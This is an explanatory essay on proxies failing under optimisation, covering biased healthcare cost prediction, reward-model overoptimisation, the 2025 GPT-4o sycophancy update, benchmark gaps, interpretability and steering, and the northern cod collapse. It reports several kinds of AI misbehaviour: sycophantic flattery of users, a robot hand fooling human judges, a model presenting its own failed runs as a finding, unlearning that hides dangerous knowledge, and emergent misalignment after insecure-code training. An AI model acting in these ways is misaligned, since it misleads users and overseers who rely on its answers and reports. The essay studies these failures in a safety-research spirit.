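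Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one has had $10,000 of treatment and the other, who finds it harder to see a doctor, has had $6,000. A programme that accepts everyone with predicted costs above $8,000 will help only the first, and that decision would be wrong even if the cost predictions were perfectly accurate. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* estimates that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

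In this case, unlike in the theorem, the gap between proxy and aim existed from the start and could be seen without pushing the score to an extreme. Developers could have anticipated it by asking why equally ill patients might cost different amounts, or found it by comparing the scores with medical signs of illness, as Obermeyer and colleagues did. Tests of how well the algorithm predicted costs would not have revealed the problem.

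The error could also be corrected. Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms* reports that changing what the algorithm predicts reduced the bias by 84 per cent. The improvement came from choosing a better target and required no new theory of health. But the change did nothing for patients who had already missed out on help, and a correction that works in a study protects patients only in places that adopt it.

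### Optimising against a model of human preferences

Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers and say which they prefer. The developers train a second neural network, the reward model, to predict these choices. They then adjust the chatbot so that its answers get high scores from the reward model. The score is a proxy for what people would prefer.

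Gao and colleagues measured what happens when developers push this score too high. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. This model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on most of the comparisons. They then used two methods to get answers that scored highly on a smaller model, whose score is called the proxy score. Best-of-n generates n answers to a question and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the chatbot itself so that its answers score higher.

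With both methods, the true score first rose and then fell, even as the proxy score went on rising. For best-of-n, the true score closely followed the formula

R = d(α − βd),

where α and β are constants for a given reward model. The distance d measures how far optimisation has moved the answers from those the chatbot gave originally. (It is the square root of a standard measure called the KL divergence.) The true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back where it started at d = α/β, so a developer who goes twice as far as the best point loses the entire gain. For reinforcement learning, the formula is R = d(α − β ln d), and the gain disappears at about 2.7 times the best distance.

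Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, then tested it with n up to 60,000, and it predicted the new results well. People had noticed over-optimisation many times before, but this formula, which has two constants, predicted its size in advance. The formula doesn't predict which faults the answers will have. But someone who knows where the true score peaks can stop there without knowing what would go wrong beyond it, much as a control engineer can use an error bound without knowing what causes the error.

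Developers commonly penalise a chatbot for moving away from its original version, but this had about the same effect on the true score as stopping the optimisation earlier. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their settings. Larger reward models and more comparisons did help, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. Larger chatbots gained less from optimisation but didn't over-optimise more.

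They also calculated the effect of periodically collecting fresh judgements and training a new reward model. If d is divided equally among k rounds, the true score rises by βd ln k, assuming that the constants stay the same and distances add up across rounds. They didn't test this, but it agrees with Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's conclusion that designers should keep updating the goal.

In their experiment, Gao and colleagues could look up the true score at any time, whereas a developer has to pay people for new judgements, which may be wrong. Gao and colleagues mention an earlier robot hand that learned to place itself so that it only appeared to human judges to be grasping a ball. Their setup can't detect errors of this kind, and their systems weren't capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately. They warn that the formulas may not hold for systems that are.

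*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that over-optimisation also occurs in some newer methods, which adjust the chatbot directly from people's comparisons without training a separate reward model. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fits these methods well when GPT-4's preferences serve as the measure of quality. Correcting for the tendency to favour long answers didn't solve the problem and may have made it worse. The correction addressed only that known flaw, so the optimisation could still exploit any others.

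Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far developers can safely optimise with a given amount of data. In their model, the best achievable improvement is roughly proportional to

√min{ln M, K},

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the largest KL divergence that the developer allows (the square of Gao and colleagues' d). Once K exceeds about ln M, further optimisation adds nothing and may do damage. Experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons fitted the predicted dependence on M closely, including when some of the comparisons were wrong.

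Developers can therefore postpone over-optimisation by collecting more preferences of the same kind, but the benefit grows very slowly. Ignoring constants, doubling the improvement that 1,000 comparisons allow would take 1,000⁴, or a trillion. The proof assumes that the quality of answers follows a bell curve and that each answer's quality is independent of the others', and the experiments again used a large reward model in place of people. The law may be different if developers can choose comparisons during training, a case Aouad and colleagues leave for later work.

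### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, and the new version turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models with several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thought the ratings probably made the problem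 worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests, asked expert staff to try the model, and gave it to a small number of users. The automated test results were good, though none of the tests was designed to measure sycophancy. The users liked the new version, but some of the experts said it felt slightly off. OpenAI gave the test results and user data more weight than the experts' impressions, and released the model.

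The trial with users was a weak check because it relied on much the same evidence as the training. OpenAI judges these trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so if people reward flattery, a flattering model will do well in both training and the trial. This is an example of safeguards that share a weakness. The experts' impressions were a more independent check, and the experts gave the only warning specific to this version.

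Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the update. The experts noticed that something had changed, although some were more concerned about tone and style. Nobody seems to have predicted how sycophantic the update would make the model.

OpenAI also reversed it quickly, in less than a week. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and late that night the company reduced much of the effect by changing the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Restoring the old model couldn't undo the effects of advice that people had already followed, and OpenAI acknowledged that such behaviour raises concerns about mental health and risky decisions.

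OpenAI then promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to hold back a model over concerns about its behaviour, even if its ratings are good. The second promise may be more useful than the test for failures the company doesn't yet know about, because it lets experts' doubts about any behaviour outweigh good ratings. Training can also change behaviour unrelated to its subject, as when the models that learned to write insecure code began giving malicious advice.

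### Benchmarks as measures of ability

People who choose or regulate AI systems usually rely on benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored tasks. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In November 2026, Epoch tested six models, including the index's top two, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own work. Hong reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that none of the six met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

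Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a comparison of six models on 11 work tasks, such as designing graphics, planning research and writing short reports. Each model had about the same background information as a new employee, and one attempt per task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did about equally well on the tasks, although GPT-6 Astra was 3 points ahead on the index. With so few tasks and attempts, luck could have hidden a real difference between them, but a small lead on the index does not guarantee better work.

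*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives several reasons why benchmarks overstate what AI can do at work. Benchmark designers often want to compare new models with older ones rather than with people, and choose tasks that are easy to grade. Developers also sometimes train a model for the test, as schools do with pupils. Only training for the test is an example of Goodhart's law. The other practices make a benchmark incomplete even if nobody is trying to raise the score.

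The October results show that an average score can conceal serious faults. The two leading models met 65 per cent of the requirements, but Epoch would have rejected or revised all of their work if an employee had submitted it. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Someone who checked only that the model had designed an experiment, run it and written up the results might have given it a good mark.

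Combining benchmarks into one index also hides differences between subjects. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the math version of the index but scored 164 on the software engineering version, 3 points behind Claude Fable 5.1. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first on their benchmark of 206 professional tasks but find it weak at software engineering. A company that needs a model for programming could easily choose the wrong one if it looked only at the overall ranking.

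Epoch's researchers tested the models on their own work because they knew about these gaps. They also check other people's benchmarks. Of eight they reviewed in October, they approved one, found three flawed, and had too little information to judge the other four. A buyer who chooses the wrong model can usually switch to another, so the harm tends to be small as long as someone examines the work. The harm could be much greater if a regulator relied on a similar score to decide that a model was too weak to be dangerous.

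Claude Fable 5.1 can usually produce an acceptable basic chart on the first attempt, so Epoch removed that task from its test and now partly automates it in its daily work. Epoch's staff made that decision by judging the charts rather than consulting the index.

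## Do simplified accounts of neural networks hold when engineers act on them?

A benchmark score describes how an AI system behaves, but engineers who want to change that behavior also need some account of what happens inside the system. Because a trained neural network is itself a complex system, they rely on simplified accounts of it when they adjust its internal state, edit the information it stores or train it further.

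### Four simplified accounts

A language model represents each word, or piece of a word, as a list of numbers, often thousands long. It passes the list through a series of layers that each change it. One part of a layer, called attention, brings in information from earlier words. Another part consists of neurons. Each neuron computes a number, called its activation, from the list, then adds a fixed pattern to the list in proportion to that number.

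Nobody can read these lists directly, so researchers look for simpler descriptions. They may keep only the few directions (fixed combinations of the numbers) along which the lists vary most, or sort similar lists into clusters and treat each cluster as one state. They may train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild each list from a few items, called features, in a large dictionary. They label each feature by looking at the text that activates it. In a simpler account, each neuron has one function. An engineer may also assume that the network stores a fact or a behaviour in one place, and that a change there will affect nothing else.

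Features became popular because individual neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in Inception v1, an image-recognition network, responds both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars (Anthropic, 2023). The usual explanation, called superposition, was that a network with more concepts than neurons has to store unrelated concepts in overlapping groups of neurons.

### Brackets and code

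In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested whether simplified versions of a network still match the original out of distribution, meaning on inputs unlike those used to fit them. They trained small two-layer networks on 200,000 sequences of brackets, with 20 types of bracket nested up to 10 deep. Brackets must close in the reverse of the order they opened, and the network had to predict which type closes next. Friedman and colleagues scored only cases where the matching opening bracket was at least 10 positions back.

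The trained networks made no mistakes on opening and closing patterns they had seen before with other bracket types. They were almost perfect on new patterns and about 75 per cent accurate on sequences with deeper nesting. The first layer seemed to calculate how deeply each bracket was nested, and the second to use that depth to find the latest unclosed bracket.

Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer's attention in three ways. In the first, they kept only the directions in which the lists varied most across 1,000 training sequences. In the second, they replaced each list with the centre of its cluster. In the third, they left the lists alone but made the network attend only to the earlier bracket it had weighted most heavily.

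With only four directions, the simplified network made nearly all the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns. On new patterns, the original was almost always right, but the simplified network often made different predictions. The version with clusters also matched the original less well on unfamiliar sequences. An engineer who had checked either version only on familiar patterns would have underestimated what the real network could do.

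For a smaller example, suppose a simplified version records only whether each opening bracket is at an odd or even level of nesting, and closes the latest one whose level matches. After `( [ ]`, it correctly closes the round bracket at level 1, because that is the latest bracket at an odd level. After `( [ { } ]`, it should close the round bracket again, but it chooses the curly one, which was at level 3 and is already closed. Someone who tested it only on sequences nested at most two deep would never see a mistake.

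Friedman and colleagues found that their simplified networks captured coarse facts, such as whether a level was odd or even, but lost finer distinctions that the original network needed in unfamiliar cases. A distinction that varies too little in the training data to be among the main directions can still determine the answer on other data.

The version with all its attention on one bracket matched the original network on new patterns, but it was slightly more accurate than the original on deeper nesting. Anyone who relied on it there would have overestimated the original's accuracy. So a simplified account can pass one out-of-distribution test and fail another, and it can either underestimate or overestimate the network it describes.

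Friedman and colleagues then trained larger networks to predict the next character in Java code, and simplified one attention component at a time. The simplified networks agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was largest for closing brackets and for names that had appeared earlier in the code. For those names, simplifying one component cut agreement to 75 per cent on Java and to as low as 61 per cent on the other languages. More deeply nested Java caused no clear gap, possibly because real code contains other clues about which bracket comes next.

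These networks were tiny by current standards, so the percentages are weak evidence about chatbots. But in larger networks too, a simplification based on directions or clusters chosen from one set of data is not guaranteed to hold on other data. The coarse model of rule 146 came with a proof that the omitted cells would never matter, and nobody has such a proof for these simplifications.

### Replacing parts of a network

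Researchers can also replace a network's parts with versions built from features. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) describes doing this to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. nuppal replaces each layer's attention and neurons with transcoders, networks that learn to reproduce what a part does using a small number of features. The part of attention that chooses relevant earlier words needs about 10 to 20 features at a time. A researcher can then trace which features lead to an answer.

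The trace explains GPT-2 only to the extent that the replacement behaves like GPT-2. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time at a single point usually made a language model's predictions about as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Tracing a whole behaviour requires autoencoders at several points, which could make the predictions even worse.

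Bushnaq added that the usual way of reporting these errors made them look small. Researchers measure prediction error with a number called the loss. A rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0, because a model's last improvements are the hardest to achieve. A replacement could therefore reproduce most of a network's easy predictions but miss much of what makes the network capable.

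### Reading neurons directly

In late 2026 several researchers argued that people had given up on neurons too early. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the AI company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that the best-known evidence for superposition was misread. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks that the cat-and-car neuron responded to a V shape found in both cats and cars.

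Cammarata also retrained Inception v1 on the same data and at the same size, but with later improvements to its design. The share of neurons in its last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99 to 100 per cent. In language models, neurons that detected one thing often came to detect related things. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters.

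A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts each sign as a separate "pole". In Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. These figures depend on where the line between jobs is drawn and how many weak activations are counted. Cammarata warns against treating them as precise and calls the essay a working hypothesis.

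Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested the idea on another Qwen model, a mixture of experts, which uses only some groups of its neurons for each word. When they switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in those groups, the loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. They then had AI agents write a short description of each neuron studied. Given the description, a judge model could tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. The descriptions also helped the agents write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion words and word pieces, which is good evidence that the descriptions captured something real.

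Tigges and colleagues tested how much the descriptions left out by removing a neuron and putting in a simulation based on its description. For strong activations, the simulation repaired 73 per cent of the damage that their method could have repaired. They tested only single neurons, not a whole network running on descriptions.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the switching-off test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss. Across Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that had to stay on fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But because the largest has so many more neurons, the number it needed for each word was about twenty times as high. A bigger network may have a smaller working part, yet give an engineer much more to read.

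Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers at Anthropic, reached a similar view of neurons in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what a neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John. It makes the word "John" more likely in both cases, which connects two subjects that otherwise seem unrelated. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. Earlier that year, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed that a description in terms of neurons can be as compact as one in terms of autoencoder features.

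Some researchers remain sceptical. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of how the best models work. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises the Goodfire work but points out that people wanted interpretability partly to anticipate new and harmful behaviour. The choice of prompts therefore matters, as it did for Friedman and colleagues. If a description failed only on rare requests, the average loss on ordinary text would hardly change.

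Readable neurons are useful because they remove one reason to think that networks are beyond understanding, but understanding the parts doesn't make the whole predictable. Suppose engineers don't understand 3 per cent of a network's neurons, and an answer depends on 50 neurons chosen independently. The chance that they don't understand at least one of the 50 is 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or about 78 per cent. Whether that matters depends on what they want to change.

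### Turning features up and down

Engineers steer a network with a feature by adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the network's internal lists of numbers while it runs. In early demonstrations, the effects matched the features' labels. For example, when Anthropic turned up a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in its model Claude 3 Sonnet, the model talked about the bridge.

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes a more systematic test. Researchers chose 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet related to social bias and politics, and varied the strength of each one. They measured general ability with multiple-choice tests of knowledge, and bias with multiple-choice questions on subjects such as age, gender, abortion and immigration. Steering any of the 29 features at strengths between −5 and 5 did little damage to general ability, but accuracy fell sharply outside that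 range.

Within the safe range, many effects were as expected. Raising a feature for opposition to abortion from −5 to 5 increased the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points. A feature for considering multiple perspectives reduced bias scores on all nine social dimensions in one test without lowering accuracy. A feature for neutrality also reduced bias on all nine but slightly lowered accuracy.

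Other effects also differed from what the labels suggested. A feature labelled "gender bias awareness" raised the gender bias score by 10 per cent and the age bias score by 13 per cent. The anti-abortion feature raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, while a feature specifically about immigrants taking jobs raised it by only 3.9 points. According to Anthropic, this happens because researchers label a feature by the text that activates it, which may not match how the feature affects the output.

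The effects on other subjects may come from connections between opinions in the network as much as from steering. In an experiment reported in *Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”* (Durmus 2024), researchers instead told the model in plain English what to believe about abortion. It chose anti-immigration answers 16 per cent of the time when told to support abortion rights in general, and 51 per cent when told to oppose abortion in general. A model that learns from people's writing may well learn that some opinions tend to go together. If so, an engineer who changes one opinion by either method can expect others to change too, but the labels don't show which ones or by how much.

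The test covered only 29 features out of millions, and answers to multiple-choice questions may differ from behaviour in conversation. But other work has found similar side-effects. In *Steering Language Model Refusal* (2024), turning up a feature to make Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini refuse harmful requests also made it refuse more harmless ones, and lowered its scores on factual recall and reasoning. Steering an unrelated feature lowered those scores by a similar amount, so part of the drop seems to come from disturbing the network at all. *SteeringSafety* (2025) uses "entanglement" for this tendency of a change aimed at one safety behaviour to alter others.

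An intervention that works on one version of a network may also fail on the next. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* compares steering against social stereotypes in models before and after fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. Steering mainly suppressed the stereotypes before fine-tuning but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs afterwards. Combined scores did not show this change.

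### Editing and removing facts

Suppose an engineer edits a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. If the edit affects only that sentence, the model may still give directions to the tower through Paris. If it weakens the model's representation of Paris, answers about the Louvre may change too. The simplified account, in which a fact is stored in one place, doesn't predict either problem.

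The parts of a neural network with the largest effect on recalling a fact are not necessarily the best parts to edit, according to a 2023 study by Hase and others that Friedman and colleagues cite. Shone and Dunlap's results suggest one reason. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although most of the neurons involved represented recognisable, related concepts. The neuron that adds "John" helps the model answer questions about both a hacking tool and a Gospel, so an engineer who switched it off to remove knowledge of the tool could also weaken an answer about the Bible. More probably, other neurons would make up for the loss, and neither answer would change.

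The opposite mistake is to assume that a model has lost a fact because its answers no longer include it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined models after "unlearning", which is training meant to remove dangerous knowledge, in this case about cyberattacks. Most of the methods tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A model with hidden knowledge would have passed a test made up of only the usual questions, but an attacker might find a way to bring the knowledge back.

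The same work also supports simple accounts of neurons. Steering a model with neurons chosen for their readable roles changed its behaviour about as well as steering it with directions trained for the purpose. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

### Training on insecure code

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes their finding that the models also began to give toxic and harmful answers to general questions. A simple account of the training, such as that it makes a model worse at writing safe code, would leave out this effect. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in a Qwen model designed for programming. It didn't appear when the training code was secure, or when the examples presented the insecure code as educational.

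Researchers call the effect emergent misalignment. They have since produced it by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Betley and colleagues found it by accident, but several researchers now think a better simple account could have predicted at least part of it.

One explanation is that training on flawed code makes the model act like a character who would do harm. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, found that one autoencoder feature was the most effective at steering a normal model towards misalignment. The documents that activated it most were quotations from morally questionable characters and prompts that tried to make a chatbot play a different role.

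Some predictions of the persona account have held up. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four open models and found that misaligned training strengthened features for deception, manipulation and similar traits. Turning up a single feature made a normal model give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time, and adjusting single features in misaligned models brought them nearly back to normal. Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for the origin of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

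*Re-Emergent Misalignment* offers a different explanation, that narrow training weakens a model's earlier safety training. Both explanations could be partly right, because Vetter and colleagues also found that misaligned training weakened features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant. The experiments with secure code show that training on code isn't enough by itself to weaken the safety training.

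Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea that the model simply adopts an evil persona. They measured how far 822 prompts were from the harmful training examples inside the model before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to those examples tended to get more harmful answers. The correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and training data, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is no relationship. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also report that a model's internal state before fine-tuning could help predict how misaligned its answers would be afterwards.

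The effect is less predictable for any one prompt than the figure of −0.73 suggests. Li and colleagues averaged the harm scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, which removes much of the variation, and reported the layer of each network that gave the best result. Distance alone can't explain why secure code is harmless, because secure and insecure programs look similar and are probably about equally distant from any given question. The distance measure can help an engineer decide which prompts to test after harmful training, but it doesn't show which training data are harmful.

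Li and colleagues also tested an account in which all misaligned models share one "misalignment direction". They took a model trained on bad medical advice, which gave misaligned answers 4.48 per cent of the time. When they removed the direction they had found in that model, the rate fell to 1.30 per cent, as the account predicts. But when they instead removed from it the direction they had found in a copy of the same original model trained on insecure code, the rate rose to 15.28 per cent.

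| Direction removed from the medical-advice model | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 4.48% |
| Its own | 1.30% |
| The insecure-code model's | 15.28% |

An engineer who assumed that models share a common direction, and reused one from another model to save effort, would have more than tripled the misalignment. Earlier work had found very similar directions in different models, but most of those models were trained on the same style of examples, in which a user asks for advice. Li and colleagues found that changing only the format of the training examples, from advice to code or the reverse, cut misalignment by 52.5 per cent on average.

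Models that Li and colleagues simply told to be evil didn't, on average, show the same link between distance and harm. This is evidence against the strongest version of the persona account, though in one of the four models the link was about as strong as after fine-tuning. The result doesn't contradict Vetter and colleagues' experiments, because changing a villain feature can strongly affect a model's behaviour even if that feature isn't the whole reason that insecure code affects it.

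The distance account also has limits. When Li and colleagues added random fragments of text to the end of a question, the average harm score for the same question varied by more than 50 points out of 100, and distance couldn't predict these changes. A direction they had fitted to a fine-tuned model's harm scores predicted them better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75, but was less accurate for reworded questions. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) questions how robust the phenomenon is, and notes that most earlier studies looked only at models becoming misaligned, not at whether they could recover.

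### Testing an account before relying on it

An account of a network can be incomplete and still predict what one change will do. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to test such predictions. Suppose a model reads "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave a drink to" and correctly continues with "Anna". A researcher thinks that a direction in the model's activations records whether the right answer is the first or second name. The researcher takes the value along that direction from a sentence where the second name is right and inserts it while the model processes the sentence about Anna and Tom. If the account is correct, the model should now answer "Tom". The account's score is the share of such swaps that turn out as predicted.

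Makelov and colleagues had warned that a swap can succeed by working through neurons that normally have no effect on the answer. Wu and colleagues reply that this reflects how networks represent things and is not an illusion, and that the disputed directions hardly worked anyway, scoring 0 to 4.2 per cent. In their own study of another language model, a simple account scored about 85 per cent even in conditions unlike those used to find it. That is a strong result for an explanation, but a safety measure with the same score would fail to work as expected in about one intervention in seven.

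A high score on swaps also doesn't rule out other changes to the model. Goyal and Daumé propose checking for three kinds of side-effect: damage to fluency and unrelated abilities, changes to behaviours closely related to the target, and failures of those related behaviours when conditions shift. Anthropic's tests of knowledge check for the first kind. A model that has learned to refuse fewer harmless requests also needs to be checked for the second, because it might refuse fewer harmful ones too.

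Before acting on a simplified account, an engineer should write down what the change will do and how large a side effect would be acceptable. Someone else should choose the tests, including prompts unlike those used to build the account and cases where a rival account predicts a different result. The two misalignment directions show why such cases matter. The common-direction account passed when each model was tested with its own direction but failed when the directions came from different models. The engineer should repeat the tests after any further training.

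A perfect test result still leaves some risk. If 3,000 independent tests reveal no serious side-effect, an engineer can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000. A rate just under that limit could mean nearly 1,000 serious side-effects a day in a service with a million daily conversations. The calculation also assumes that real conversations resemble the tests. Control engineers can rely on an error bound for a whole range of unfamiliar systems, but nobody has yet derived a comparable bound for steering or fine-tuning a large language model.

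Many uses of a simplified account don't require it to be safe for changing the network. For example, an account can be useful if it correctly flags a suspicious answer for a person to examine. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of explaining networks completely. It now concentrates on work such as detecting misbehaviour that a model doesn't mention in its written reasoning, and finding the causes of past incidents.

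## Can errors be noticed and corrected in time?

Flagging a suspicious answer helps only if somebody examines it before anyone relies on it. The control engineers' case for rough models also depends on timing, because a correction that comes too late may achieve nothing or make matters worse. Fisheries and nature reserves are good places to test whether errors are corrected in time, because managers there have acted on simple models for decades and we can see what happened.

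### How the northern cod disappeared

Northern cod live off Newfoundland and Labrador and once supported one of the largest fisheries in the world. Catches peaked at 810,000 tonnes in 1968, according to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026). Nobody can count the fish, so scientists worked backwards from the catch. If boats have landed a million cod that hatched in the same year, that year must have produced at least a million, plus however many died naturally. This estimate is reliable only once most of those fish are dead. For fish still in the sea, scientists also needed trawl surveys by research vessels and the commercial catch rate, which is the weight of fish that boats catch for a given amount of fishing.

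A catch rate can stay high as fish numbers fall if the remaining fish gather in dense patches and skippers know where to look. The simplest way to use a catch rate, which is to assume that half as many fish will produce half the catch rate, then underestimates the decline. *Spatial and temporal variation in the density of northern cod* (Hutchings, 1996) reports that between 1981 and 1992 the share of survey tows that caught less than 100 kilograms rose from 76 to 97 per cent, while the share that caught 100 to 500 kilograms fell from 22 to 2 per cent. The share that caught more than 500 kilograms stayed at about 1.5 per cent until 1992, and then fell to zero.

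Suppose the three kinds of tow average 30, 250 and 800 kilograms. The average survey tow then falls from about 90 kilograms to 46, while a skipper who fishes only the dense patches still averages 800. The skipper's catches don't show the decline until the last dense patch is gone.

Most fleets would see some decline. For illustration, suppose the catch rate is proportional to the square root of the number of fish. If the stock falls by 75 per cent, a quarter of it remains, and the square root of a quarter is a half, so the catch rate falls by only 50 per cent. A manager who assumes simple proportion will think there are twice as many fish as there are. If the manager sets each quota to take 20 per cent of the estimated stock, the fleet takes a growing share of the real one:

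| Fish left | Catch rate | Overestimate of the stock | Share of the real stock that the quota takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | None | 20% |
| 64% | 80% | 1.25 times | 25% |
| 25% | 50% | 2 times | 40% |
| 9% | 30% | 3.3 times | 67% |

This manager does measure the system and does correct the quota. The quota comes down every time, but more slowly than the stock.

The worst real overestimate, according to Edmonds and ní Aodha, was also about a factor of two, but the catch rate may not have been the main reason for it. In *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse*, Shelton (2005) recalculated past stock sizes from research surveys alone. Shelton found that using commercial catch rates had contributed to overestimates in some years, but found no evidence that the assumed relationship between catch rate and stock size was a significant factor in the collapse.

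The surveys could also mislead. Myers and Cadigan (1994), in *Was an increase in natural mortality responsible for the collapse*, examined an analysis that attributed the collapse to natural deaths and assumed that a survey's errors for fish of different ages were independent. But a vessel that trawls through a dense patch can overcount five-, six- and seven-year-olds together. An analyst who assumes independence will take this as three separate signs of a large stock, and if those fish are never caught, natural deaths will seem an obvious explanation.

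Scientists still disagree about why the cod collapsed. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's current model includes a sharp rise in natural deaths. At the peak in the model, around 1992 to 1994, only about 8 per cent of older cod would have survived a year even without fishing. Capelin, a small fish that cod eat, had collapsed in 1991. If natural deaths did rise that much, a fishing quota that would have been safe in an ordinary decade was far too high.

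Inshore fishermen warned that the official figures were wrong. Many of them used fixed gear, which can't follow the fish, so their catches were a partly independent check on those of the offshore trawlers. By 1990 the government had also published an independent review of the stock, but it didn't announce a moratorium until 2 July 1992. Chisholm's *The Role of Weak Fisheries Science in the Northern Cod Stock Collapse* considers how useful the weak science was in legitimising federal policy. Uncertain estimates make it easier to put off a decision that will eliminate thousands of jobs.

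### Thirty years of waiting

The cod recovered slowly after the fishery closed. The spawning stock kept falling until 1995, and the government lifted the moratorium only in 2024. At the start of 2026, Fisheries and Oceans Canada estimated the spawning stock at 542,000 tonnes, with a 95 per cent range of 423,000 to 696,000. It gave a 70 per cent probability that the stock was in its "healthy zone", which on these figures begins at about 475,000 tonnes.

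The assessment contains a warning about that label. Scientists define the zones by the stock size that would support the largest sustainable catch, and they have repeatedly revised that size downwards. The stock's status has therefore improved more than the amount of fish has. If the healthy zone began at 600,000 tonnes, for example, the same 542,000 tonnes would fall short of it. Oceana Canada's *Improved Northern Cod Outlook Doesn’t Mean Recovery* (2026) similarly objects that calling the stock healthy obscures how far it still has to recover.

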